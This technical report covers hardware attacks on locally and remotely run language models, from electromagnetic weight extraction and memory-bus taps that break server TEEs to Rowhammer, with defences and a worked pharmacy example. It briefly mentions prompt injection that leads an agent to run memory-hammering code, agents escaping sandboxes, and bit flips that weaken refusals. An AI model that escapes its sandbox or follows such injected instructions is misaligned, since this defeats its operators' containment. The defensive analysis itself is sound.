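TZ-LLM protects weights from malware that controls the phone, but Wang and colleagues exclude attackers who open the phone and attack its memory. Most TEE designs exclude similar attacks, and this matters far more for an edge device than for a server.

Edge devices and servers differ more in physical access than in ECC. The owner of an RTX A6000 can turn on ECC with one command, but no chip provides the guards, locked racks and access logs of a data centre. A company that sells a robot with a secret model inside gives every buyer a copy of the model. A buyer has unlimited time, can ruin a few robots while practising, and needs to succeed only once if every robot contains the same weights. Someone who wants a clinic's patient notes, by contrast, has to get hold of the clinic's own laptop.

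Keeping a server in a data centre reduces the risk of physical attack but doesn't remove it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists threats from technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and authorities who compel access. Customers also can't see where a rented server is. Daniel Genkin, who worked on two of the attacks described below, told Goodin (2025) that he has "no way to verify if it's in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement" (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

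### Copying from storage, ports and memory

The cheapest attack is to copy the weights with software, as in the *Tessera* test on a Jetson board. This requires administrator rights, which the owner of a PC or development board already has, and only ordinary programming skill. The only expense is the device.

If the device is locked, a thief can try to read its storage directly. Many laptops have a removable drive that he can plug into another computer. A phone's storage chip is soldered to the board, so removing and reading it takes the tools and skill of a data-recovery firm. In both cases, he gets readable weights and documents only if the storage is unencrypted.

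Embedded boards may also have debug ports, which engineers use during development to inspect the processor. An open port can give anyone with a cheap adapter a command line with full rights, or direct access to memory. Manufacturers can disable or lock these ports before shipping. A processor's datasheet only shows that the ports can be secured, so an assessor needs confirmation from the board's maker that they were.

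A cold boot attack recovers data from memory after the power goes off. The charge in DRAM fades over seconds, or minutes if the chips are very cold. A thief with a running but locked laptop may be able to reboot it into their own software, or move its memory modules to another machine, and read the remaining data. The equipment is cheap, though the timing takes practice.

Weights are hard to copy accurately with this attack. An eight-bit Llama-3-8B has about 65 billion bits, so if one in a thousand faded, the copy would contain 65 million errors. Almalky and colleagues' tests with random bit flips don't show how damage on that scale would affect the model. Prompts are more exposed, since a text with a few wrong letters is still readable. The most useful thing for an attacker to recover would be the key to the encrypted drive, which unlocks an intact copy of everything on it.

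### Electromagnetic measurements

A processor emits weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the data it handles. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover weights from two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. The attack doesn't require a software flaw, and encrypting the storage or memory doesn't stop it because the processor works on decrypted weights.

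The researchers removed each board's heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and put a probe beside nearby capacitors. A fast oscilloscope recorded the signal while the network processed known inputs. A neural network adds up its products in steps. In the simplest case, each step adds one weight *w* times its input *x* to the running sum *s*:

*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = *s*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>.

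For each possible weight, an attacker who knows the previous sum and the input can calculate the new sum and predict the signal from the number of bits that are ones or that change. Over millions of recordings, the predictions for the correct weight match the signal best. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has only 35,330 possible values, so the attacker can try them all.

Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning the recordings took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports about 15 million recordings on the Nano. The attacker also has to know the model's architecture and study an identical board to learn when each weight affects the signal. These requirements rule out a passer-by, but not a competitor who has bought two of the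 devices.

These results come from EfficientNet, a small image classifier, and the main experiments recovered filters from its first two layers. Horvath and colleagues conclude that well-resourced attackers could manage "moderate-size models". Most language models are much larger. At five minutes per weight, recovering TinyLlama's 1.1 billion weights would take one computer about 10,000 years, or 1,000 computers about ten years. Recovering a LoRA add-on with two million weights, trained on an organisation's private documents, would take 1,000 computers about a week. These are extrapolations, and the signal from a language model may be harder to interpret.

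NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. This advice is reasonable for a factory that owns its boards, but it doesn't help a vendor whose customers own them.

### Voltage faults and lasers

An attacker can also deliberately cause errors in the processor. A brief drop in the supply voltage, a laser pulse or another burst of radiation can make it skip or miscalculate a step. The attacker may target the check that blocks unsigned software or keeps a debug port closed, and then use software to copy the weights. A laser attack needs a laboratory. The equipment for a voltage attack can be fairly cheap, but finding the right moment takes expertise and many attempts.

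AMD is designing new chips to resist such attacks. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, three versions of its Versal AI Edge processors will have a layer of sensors on the back of the silicon and will not start after tampering. IlSoftware.it's *Chip AMD più sicuri* adds that AMD has improved the detection of voltage faults in response to laboratory attacks on its earlier products. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so nobody has tested the chips independently. AMD's response is evidence that fault attacks can work against processors, but it does not show that anyone has carried one out on a language model.

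### Tapping the memory of a server

Since 2025, researchers have used cheap hardware to break the TEEs in servers. All four attacks below place an interposer between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs attacked | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Access to read and change SGX memory; decrypted data from AMD's TEE |
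| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's TEE indirectly | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a guest protected by AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | On TDX, a guest's memory and forged attestation; less on AMD |

The costs come from the researchers and, for WireTap, from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They exclude the expertise needed to design the equipment, but the DDRop team has published its design. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000. They built their own equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

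TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the operating system or hypervisor, which a TEE is supposed to withstand. An attacker with that control needs little time at the machine. Goodin gives three minutes for TEE.fail, and the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit server memory encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data in the same location. If a location can hold only a few values, someone watching the bus can learn the ciphertext for each and recognise it later. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's signing key piece by piece this way. Older PCs with SGX are better protected on this point than new servers, because their stronger encryption produces a different ciphertext each time. That encryption covered only a few hundred megabytes, and Goodin explains that it would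 slow a server with terabytes of memory too much.

Weights would be hard to read from such a dictionary because a 16-byte block of them has too many possible values. With a stolen Intel attestation key, an attacker can instead sign the evidence for a program that runs in ordinary memory, and a vendor that relies on attestation will send the weights to that program. Battering RAM is more direct because it lets an attacker read SGX memory, including any model stored there.

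In one TEE.fail demonstration involving a language model service, Chuang and colleagues attacked software called dstack and ran a chat program that passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE. They could use evidence from a graphics card in another computer because NVIDIA's report does not tie the card to a particular virtual machine. In a real deployment, the operator could have read conversations that users would have believed were private. The demonstration concerned the privacy of prompts and did not extract a model's weights.

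Stronger encryption of the data would not hide memory addresses. According to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), the processor sends them unencrypted even when it encrypts an enclave's data. A language model looks up each token of a prompt in a table, so the addresses alone might reveal the prompt. This is an inference from how the models work and needs testing.

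### How Intel, AMD and NVIDIA replied

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption does not protect against physical attacks of this kind. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, so a tool that checks servers against that catalogue can miss the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

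Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the DDRop attack could still forge attestation with the mode turned on. DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly.

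AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP and announces no mitigations. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against cold boot attacks, where the machine is off, but does not cover someone who taps the memory while the machine is running. Both companies repeated their position after DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

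NVIDIA was less definite, telling Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its cards. Goodin counts NVIDIA among the companies that exclude physical attacks, but also found material in which NVIDIA claims protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A buyer should rely on the product's written threat model rather than on such a claim.

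### A server TEE in a shop or factory

Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. A company that puts the same server in the back room of a shop doesn't have that protection unless it secures the room itself. Yet Goodin reports that chip makers and many of their customers promote TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat.

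The enclaves of an edge server with a Xeon D are still useful against malware and a dishonest remote administrator, but much weaker against a technician who can open the case and has taken over the operating system. Intel does not mention the Xeon D in its two notices. However, the chip supports up to 64 GB of enclave memory, so it probably uses the same kind of encryption as larger Xeons, and its owner should assume the same weakness.

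Theft of the whole server is a different risk. Memory encryption protects the data in memory if the thief unplugs the server, because the chips then hold only fading ciphertext. Goodin reports that Cloudflare, an internet company, uses AMD's memory encryption for this purpose. If the thief plugs the server in again, what they can get depends on how it starts up and whether its disks unlock automatically.

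The remedies now in use mostly depend on the hardware being in a data centre. Some services check that a TEE is running in a known cloud, a test that a shop's server cannot pass. Others accept only listed processors. A retailer could list its own servers, but that would identify the machine without showing whether anyone had opened it.

### What edge hardware does well

Phones and many embedded boards are harder to tap than a server because their memory is soldered to the board or stacked on the processor. This leaves no socket for inserting an interposer or removing a module, which blocks quick bus tapping and cold boot attacks that move the memory to another machine. An attacker would need specialised equipment to reach the connections and might destroy the device.

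It is unclear how well soldering the memory resists a well-equipped laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop because the attack targets cloud servers. They did not test whether soldered memory would stop it. If the device does not encrypt its memory, a successful tap gives the attacker the weights directly. Soldering also does not protect against BarraCUDA, which needs only a probe near the chip.

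Many phone and embedded processors contain a key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The chip can use the key, but ordinary software cannot read it. Storage encrypted with this key cannot be decrypted in another device, so a thief who removes a phone's storage chip gets only ciphertext. Phones usually combine the key with the owner's passcode, so the thief has to guess the passcode on the phone itself, which can limit the rate of guesses.

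An attacker with laboratory equipment can sometimes extract secrets from inside a chip. TechRadar describes a researcher who recovered part of an encrypted configuration file from an older AMD chip by observing the back of the silicon with light. AMD said this was outside the chip's threat model. The chip was an FPGA, whose circuits the customer configures, so the result is only indirect evidence about phones.

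With secure boot, each piece of software checks the signature of the next one before running it, starting from code built into the chip. This prevents a thief from starting the device with his own operating system to copy the storage or read data left in memory before it fades. Secure boot doesn't stop someone who exploits a flaw in approved software, and an attacker may be able to skip the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage. The owner of a PC can usually turn secure boot off. On an embedded board, the product's maker often has to enable it by permanently setting fuses, so a board that supports secure boot may have shipped without it enabled.

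Encrypted storage works best when the device is off and someone has to enter a passcode to unlock it. A shop camera or warehouse robot has to restart by itself after a power cut, so it must obtain the key without anyone present. Anyone who steals it can switch it on and let it decrypt the model. Protecting the weights then depends on secure boot, closed debug ports and the running software having no exploitable flaws. For an unattended device, the threat model should state what unlocks the storage and whether a thief would get that along with the device.

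## Choosing defences when hardware protection is missing, with a worked example

Nobody can add ECC or a TEE to a phone or an embedded board after buying it. The device's owner or software developer can still decide which programs run on it, how to configure it and whether to check the model while it runs. It makes sense to start with the measures that shut attackers out altogether, then use the others against any attackers who remain.

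### Keeping untrusted code off the machine

A Rowhammer attack needs a hostile program running on the machine. If no such program can run, missing ECC matters only for accidental errors. Keeping hostile programs out is realistic on a kiosk or a single-purpose robot, but harder on a workstation. Untrusted code can arrive there with a downloaded model, a package that a training script installs, or an agent's sandbox (The Next Web, *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, 2026).

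Some older model formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and labels, so there is no embedded code to run, but a malformed file might still exploit a bug in the loading program.

Agents that write and run their own programs need more care. Someone who can only send prompts cannot hammer memory, but an instruction hidden in a document may get the agent to run a program that does. A sandbox restricts which files that program can open, but the program usually still shares DRAM with everything else on the machine. Agents can also escape sandboxes. The Next Web mentions escapes at OpenAI in July 2026 and at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, neither of which needed a hardware flaw. Running generated code on a separate machine is safest. If that is impractical, denying the sandbox access to the graphics card at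 least rules out attacks on the card's memory, which have to run on the card.

### ECC, the IOMMU and NVIDIA's August 2026 advice

Where untrusted programs have to share the machine, its hardware settings matter more. NVIDIA issued Security Notice 5873 on 21 August 2026, four days before Lin and colleagues published GPUThor, the attack that defeated ECC on an RTX A6000. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA recommends that operators:

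- turn on system-level ECC on every card that supports it;
- turn on the IOMMU and verify that it isolates the card from main memory;
- use data-centre products where they need higher assurance;
- monitor corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows;
- review who shares each card.

ECC is not a complete remedy, and OSG warns that a driver update isn't one either.

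NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the card to control of the computer. Only the weaker claim, "substantially limit", is right. With ECC and the IOMMU both on, Lin and colleagues could no longer use the errors that the card detected, but the one triple flip it misclassified was still enough to gain root.

The IOMMU also doesn't protect weights stored on the card, because an attacker who corrupts the card's page tables can reach other programs' data in the card's own memory. Even when the IOMMU is on, Linux can run it in a pass-through mode that lets the card reach all of main memory, so an administrator has to check the mode too.

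The advice to use data-centre products fits the published results, since nobody has flipped bits in those cards' HBM with an ordinary program. The Next Web relays a report that the attack's last stage, gaining root from a flipped bit, could also work on an A100, because the card has the same class of error correction. An attacker would still have to flip a bit in the A100's memory first.

The researchers add two recommendations of their own: not to share a card between customers who don't trust each other, and to treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. The second is useful only if the operator has already decided how to respond, for instance by stopping all untrusted jobs and reloading the model. The researchers say a full fix needs new memory hardware, either with ECC that can repair several bits or with better tracking of activated rows. They plan to release the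 attack code on 15 November 2026, so anyone who runs a shared workstation has a reason to change its settings before then.

### Refreshing memory more often

The owner of a DDR5 desktop without system-level ECC may be able to raise the memory's refresh rate. The Phoenix researchers recommended tripling it, which they said "stopped Phoenix from triggering bit flips on our test systems", according to The Hacker News. Tripling the rate caused the 8.4 per cent slowdown mentioned earlier.

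Tripling the rate shortens DDR5's refresh period from 32 milliseconds to about 10.7, so an attacker has time for only a third as many activations. At about 45 nanoseconds each, the attacker can still make about 240,000, far more than the few thousand to few tens of thousands that researchers have found can flip bits in recent memory. The shorter period alone therefore doesn't explain why the flips stopped. Target row refresh operates during refresh commands, so tripling their number probably gives it more chances to catch the attack. Someone might still design a new attack for the higher rate. Some desktop boards offer the setting in their firmware, but laptops and phones seldom do, so most edge devices lack this option.

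### What it costs to check the weights

Software can partly replace ECC for the weights, because they don't change while the model runs. A program calculates a hash of the weights, a short value that changes if any bit does, and compares it with the one the developer published. The program must read the copy in DRAM that the model is using, because Rowhammer doesn't change the file on disk.

A model with eight billion weights at four bits each fills 4 GB. If the memory supplies 50 GB a second, reading them all takes

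4 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.08 s.

The model reads nearly all its weights for every token, so this is also about the least time it needs to generate one. Calculating the hash takes longer than reading. At 2 GB a second it takes

4 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 2 s,

or as long as 25 tokens. Both speeds are round numbers, and whoever designs the check should measure them on the actual device.

The interval between checks determines how long a corrupted model can run. Suppose the model pauses for each check. A bit that flips just after the check reads it goes unnoticed until the next check.

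| Running time between checks | Extra time for a 2-second hash | Most tokens a corrupted model can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds (one reply of 200 tokens) | 12.5% | 200 |
| 1 minute | 3.3% | 750 |
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 7,500 |
| 1 hour | 0.06% | 45,000 |

A program that checks the weights after every reply can hold the reply back until the check passes. The user then waits 18 seconds for the whole reply instead of watching it appear.

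Alternatively, the program can hash the weights in blocks of 10 MB, one after each token. That adds 5 milliseconds to the 80 each token takes, or about 6 per cent, and checks the whole model every 400 tokens. The user sees no pause, but may have read up to 400 tokens from a damaged model before the program raises the alarm. The 400 reference hashes take up only about 13 KB.

If the check fails, the program should load a fresh copy from storage into a different part of memory, because the same weak cell could flip again. An attacker who flips a bit in a stored hash causes a false alarm rather than a missed error. But an attacker who controls the operating system can disable the check, so it protects against Rowhammer and accidental errors but not against malware with full control.

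*RADAR* (2021) proposes a check that needs less computation. It masks the weights in each group, adds them up and keeps a two-bit signature of the sum. In a simulation, this took less than 1 per cent of the running time of ResNet-18, an image classifier. However, an attacker who knows the method can flip a second bit in the group to cancel the first flip's effect on the sum. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), Liu and Chen did this with two flips on all three models they tried. An attacker has no practical way to do the same to a cryptographic hash.

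*SANAI* (2026) stores the check bits in the weights themselves. Its main design takes blocks of 16 eight-bit weights and overwrites the lowest bit of 14 of them with check bits, disguised with a secret key. It detects any single bit flip in a block. The test used a chip design and a small image network. The method would suit four-bit weights less well, because the lowest bit makes up much more of a four-bit weight's value.

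### Using a test prompt instead of a hash

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a model for damage by running it. The developer runs a fixed test prompt through the undamaged model and stores the numbers the last layer produces just before the model picks a token. Later, the program runs the same prompt again and compares the results. A changed weight in an early layer alters everything calculated from it, so almost any serious damage changes the last layer's numbers. Because the comparison is exact, the device has to do the arithmetic the same way each time.

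The researchers flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models. With a test prompt of 200 tokens, the check caught between 91.1 and 99.8 per cent of the flips. Five of the ten models fell short of the abstract's claim of more than 94 per cent at this length. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Checking after every reply of up to 200 tokens added between 1 and 7.7 per cent to the running time. A one-token prompt added less time but caught less than half of the flips, while a 1,000-token prompt caught at least 96.8 per cent and added up to 28.9 per cent.

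LM-Fix also caught every case of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 bit flips to weaken a model's refusals. It can then repair up to 50 damaged weights in a layer from redundant data, which adds 1.9 to 5 per cent to the model's memory use. The repair was over 100 times faster than reloading the model, which helps a device that would otherwise have to download it again.

The attackers in these tests knew the model but did not try to evade the check. A single test prompt leaves some room for evasion. Many models look up each incoming token in a table of weights, and a prompt of 200 tokens uses only a few of the table's rows. If the model doesn't reuse that table in its output layer, flipping a bit in the row for a token outside the prompt doesn't affect the test result. An attacker who knows the prompt could look for these unused rows, whereas a hash covers every bit.

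Hashing may even be faster than the test on an edge device. Tahmasivand and colleagues measured their overhead on an A100, which processes a prompt very quickly. At the speeds given earlier for the TZ-LLM board, a 200-token test of the eight-bit Llama-3-8B would take about 5 seconds on the neural processor or 64 seconds on the CPU cores. Hashing that model's 8.1 GB at 2 GB a second would take about 4 seconds.

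Tahmasivand and colleagues also suggest checking only every few minutes, because a useful bit flip on a graphics card took around 30 hours in the research available in 2025. GPUThor is far faster when ECC is off, so that argument no longer holds for the cards it affects.

### Making the model less sensitive to flips

Liu and Chen try to make a bit flip less harmful instead of detecting it. They traced single-bit failures in three models and found the pattern described earlier, in which the damaged weight multiplies an unusually large input. In Llama-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. The damaged weight multiplied an input that reached 9.44, the largest of the layer's 4,096.

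Their method, Rotated Robustness, spreads each large input over many positions. It uses a matrix *Q* that rotates a list of numbers without changing its overall length. Multiplying by *Q* and then by its transpose *Q*<sup>T</sup> has no effect, so

*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*<sup>T</sup>*W*).

The developer calculates *Q*<sup>T</sup>*W* once and stores it in place of the original weights. The device multiplies the inputs by *Q* as it runs. In the smallest case, the inputs (*a*, 0) become (*a*/√2, *a*/√2). Repeating this step *d* times spreads one input over 2<sup>*d*</sup> positions and divides its size by 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>. With 4,096 positions, *d* is 12 and the input of 9.44 shrinks to 9.44 ÷ 64, or about 0.15. Each position also receives shares of other inputs, so its total may be larger. To save work, the method spreads small inputs less widely than large ones.

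The table compares it with three other methods that Liu and Chen tested on eight-bit models. FaR rewires the most important connections, and QuaRot is an existing rotation method developed for quantization. The second column gives the number of chosen bit flips needed to push perplexity above 100, across eight models. The third gives the number of bits an attacker had to change to reproduce a known single-bit failure.

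| Method | Flips to exceed perplexity 100 | Bits to reproduce a one-bit failure | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 to 18 | 1 | None |
| FaR | 46 at most | 1 to 6 | 51 to 221% |
| RADAR | 100 at most | 2 | None to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40 to more than 100 | 2,714 to 12,341 | 4 to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to more than 100 | 1,906 to 12,197 | 0.5 to 10% |

Six of the eight models with Rotated Robustness were still below the limit when the test stopped at 100 flips. QuaRot did equally well on the five largest, so a developer who uses such a rotation for quantization may already have most of the benefit. Rotated Robustness added 5 to 14 per cent to the time for processing a prompt and less than 1 per cent to the model's size. These timings come from an H200, a data-centre card. FaR and RADAR might run faster on the hardware they were designed for.

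In the test with chosen flips, the attacker could see the rotated weights and recalculated the best target after every flip, but did not know the rotation. In the other test, the attacker knew everything about the defence but only tried to recreate one particular failure. Liu and Chen say that thousands of bits is not a minimum for every attack. They also flipped bits only in the main weight matrices, so an attacker could target the step sizes instead. The tests measured gibberish and general accuracy, not the insertion of a single false fact, and included no four-bit models.

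The study also indicates that ruinous bits are rare. Liu and Chen flipped about 15.7 million random bits in an undefended eight-bit Qwen2.5-7B in each of 1,000 trials, and perplexity rose above 100 in 3.4 per cent of them. If single bits caused these failures, as in the cases they traced, the model has roughly 115 such bits among 52 billion. An attacker able to flip 900,000 randomly placed bits, as GPUThor could in a model of about this size on an A6000, would have about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching one without moving the model in memory. The undefended Llama-2-7B failed in only 0.1 per cent of trials. With the rotation, none of the four models tested this way failed in 1,000 trials.

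### Data left behind in graphics memory

Some attacks read data without changing it. Each group of cores on a graphics chip has a small, fast local memory for the numbers it is working on. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that some chips don't clear this memory when one program finishes and another starts, so the second program can read what the first left behind. Neither ECC nor a hash of the weights detects this, because both only check whether data has changed.

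An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a piece of a program, and 181 MB over one query to a seven-billion-weight model. From this, Sorensen and Khlaaf reconstructed the model's answers with only a few wrong or missing words. The attacker needs an ordinary program that can use the card while the model is running. The model must also be public, because the leaked data contains only some of its weights and the attacker needs the rest to work out the words. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers replaced one routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a more typical version.

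They tested 11 devices and found the leak on chips from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. The fixes vary:

- Apple said that its A17 and M3 chips contain a fix. In January 2024 an iPad with an A12 no longer leaked, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still did.
- Qualcomm released firmware that, according to SC Media, covers the Snapdragon 845. Older chips such as the Snapdragon 835 might still have been exposed.
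- Imagination, whose graphics units are in some phones, fixed the leak in a software release of December 2023, after Google found it on some of the company's chips.
- AMD created a mode that stops programs from running on the card in parallel and clears data between them, as AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* explains. A bulletin on a related leak, AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, says that the mode is off by default and reduces performance. AMD began to release it in May 2024.

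NVIDIA and Arm said the leak did not affect their chips, and the researchers did not find it on the two Intel configurations they tested. Most of this information dates from early 2024. For an older phone or an AMD card, someone still has to check the installed firmware and settings.

On phones, the researchers could rarely run a hostile program on the graphics chip while another app was in the foreground, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A developer can also make the software clear local memory after each step, but the code that needs changing is often deep in somebody else's library. It is simpler to keep untrusted programs off the graphics chip, if the device allows it.

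### Sending sensitive work to an attested server

A device can also pass some requests to a better-protected server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, does this for Apple's own AI features. The iPhone handles smaller requests itself and encrypts larger ones for specific Apple servers. It sends a request only to servers whose signed evidence shows that they run software listed in a public log. Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect, and says the servers keep no user data after they reply. The user still has to trust Apple's chips and the people who guard its data centres.

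A developer with its own model can build something similar on a rented server with a confidential graphics card. The app has to check the attestation before it sends anything, because a website's claim that the server is "confidential" gives the user no evidence. This setup needs a network connection, and it adds the server's operator as a possible attacker. Attacks on the memory bus matter here because someone who works in the building may be able to open the machine.

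### One model on three machines

Suppose a pharmacy chain has adapted an open model with eight billion weights to answer questions about medicines. The four-bit version takes up 4 GB. It runs in the chain's Android app, on a kiosk in each shop and on a rented server, which the app uses for documents too long for the phone.

Customers' questions reveal their illnesses, so keeping them private matters most. The integrity of the weights comes next, because a damaged model could state the wrong dose. The pharmacy chain trained the model on its own leaflets and not on patient records, so it decides not to treat the weights as secret. It therefore doesn't have to count the phone's owner as an attacker. Availability matters least, since a pharmacist can answer instead.

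A customer can get a bad answer from any of the three machines by sending misleading prompts, and none of the hardware prevents this. The chain has to test the four-bit version separately for this weakness. It records the following for the remaining attackers.

| Item checked | Phone | Kiosk with a standard Jetson Orin board | Rented server with a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted programs | Other apps | None, if the kiosk runs only signed software | None in the chain's virtual machine; other customers' elsewhere on the server |
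| ECC on the memory that holds the weights | Undocumented, so assumed absent | No system-level ECC | On, confirmed from inside the virtual machine |
| Published Rowhammer flips | None on LPDDR5, which remains untested | None on LPDDR5, which remains untested | On HBM2, with special test equipment only |
| TEE around the running model | No | No | Yes, on the processor and the card |
| Leak through local graphics memory | Depends on the chip and firmware | NVIDIA says its chips are unaffected | NVIDIA says its chips are unaffected |
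| People with physical access | Owner, thief | Customers, shop staff, thief | Provider's staff |

### The phone

The most likely attackers are a malicious app and malware that has taken over Android. Android's barriers between apps stop an ordinary app from reading the questions, provided the owner installs updates. On chips with no confirmed fix for LeftoverLocals, the chain runs the model on the CPU, which is slower but leaves no data in the GPU's local memory.

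The app hashes the weights when it loads them and then checks one block after each token. It doesn't save conversations, so a thief who unlocks the phone can read at most the one on the screen. Malware with full control of the phone can read each question as the customer types it, and the chain has no defence against that.

The strongest claim it can justify is: "When the app answers on your phone, your question stays there, and other apps can't ordinarily read it. The app checks the model for changes while it runs. Malware that controls your phone can read your questions and defeat the check, and we don't know how well your phone's memory resists Rowhammer."

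### The kiosk

If the kiosk works as intended, customers cannot install programs on it, so the chain worries less about Rowhammer than about someone plugging a device into a port or carrying the kiosk away. It locks the case, blocks unused ports, closes the board's debug port and sets the fuses that enforce secure boot. It also encrypts the storage, but the kiosk unlocks the storage automatically at startup, including when a thief turns the kiosk on.

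The chain accepts that such a thief may copy the model. To protect customers' questions, the software erases the conversation and the key-value cache when the customer finishes, or after two minutes without a touch. It also hashes the whole model before each conversation. This takes two seconds, which is acceptable because the kiosk is idle for most of the day. With no hostile program on the board, this check mainly catches accidental errors.

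The claim is: "The kiosk runs only software we have signed. It checks the model before each conversation and erases the conversation afterwards. Someone who steals the kiosk may be able to copy the model. A flaw in our software, or tampering with the board, could expose later conversations."

### The rented server

Here the attackers include other customers of the provider, its administrators and the technicians who can open the machine. The chain rents a whole graphics card, so that no other customer's program runs on it, and confirms that ECC is on. The app's encrypted connection ends inside the protected virtual machine, and the app checks the attestation of both the processor and the card before it sends a document.

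Even with those checks, a dishonest operator might steal attestation keys or pass off evidence from a graphics card elsewhere as its own, as in the TEE.fail attack. A flaw in the chain's program could also leak documents from inside the TEE, and attestation would not reveal the flaw.

The chain can say: "The cloud provider's administrators cannot read your document or alter the model with software alone, unless the protections in the processor or graphics card have an exploitable flaw. We rely on the provider to keep people from tampering with the hardware."

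### An overclaim and its correction

The chain's marketing department proposes this sentence for the app: "Long documents go to our secure server, which protects your privacy better than your phone, because phones have no ECC and no secure enclave."

The chain shows only that nobody has documented ECC on the phone, which may still have it. The phone almost certainly has a TEE, though the model does not run inside it. Even if both statements about the hardware were true, the conclusion about privacy would not follow. ECC doesn't hide data, and the server's TEE doesn't protect against malware on the phone, which can read the document before the app sends it.

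The server's advantages concern the model. A corrected version would be: "Our server protects the model against tampering better than your phone can, because it has ECC and runs the model in a TEE. It does not make your document more private, because the document starts on your phone and sending it creates a second place where someone might read it."
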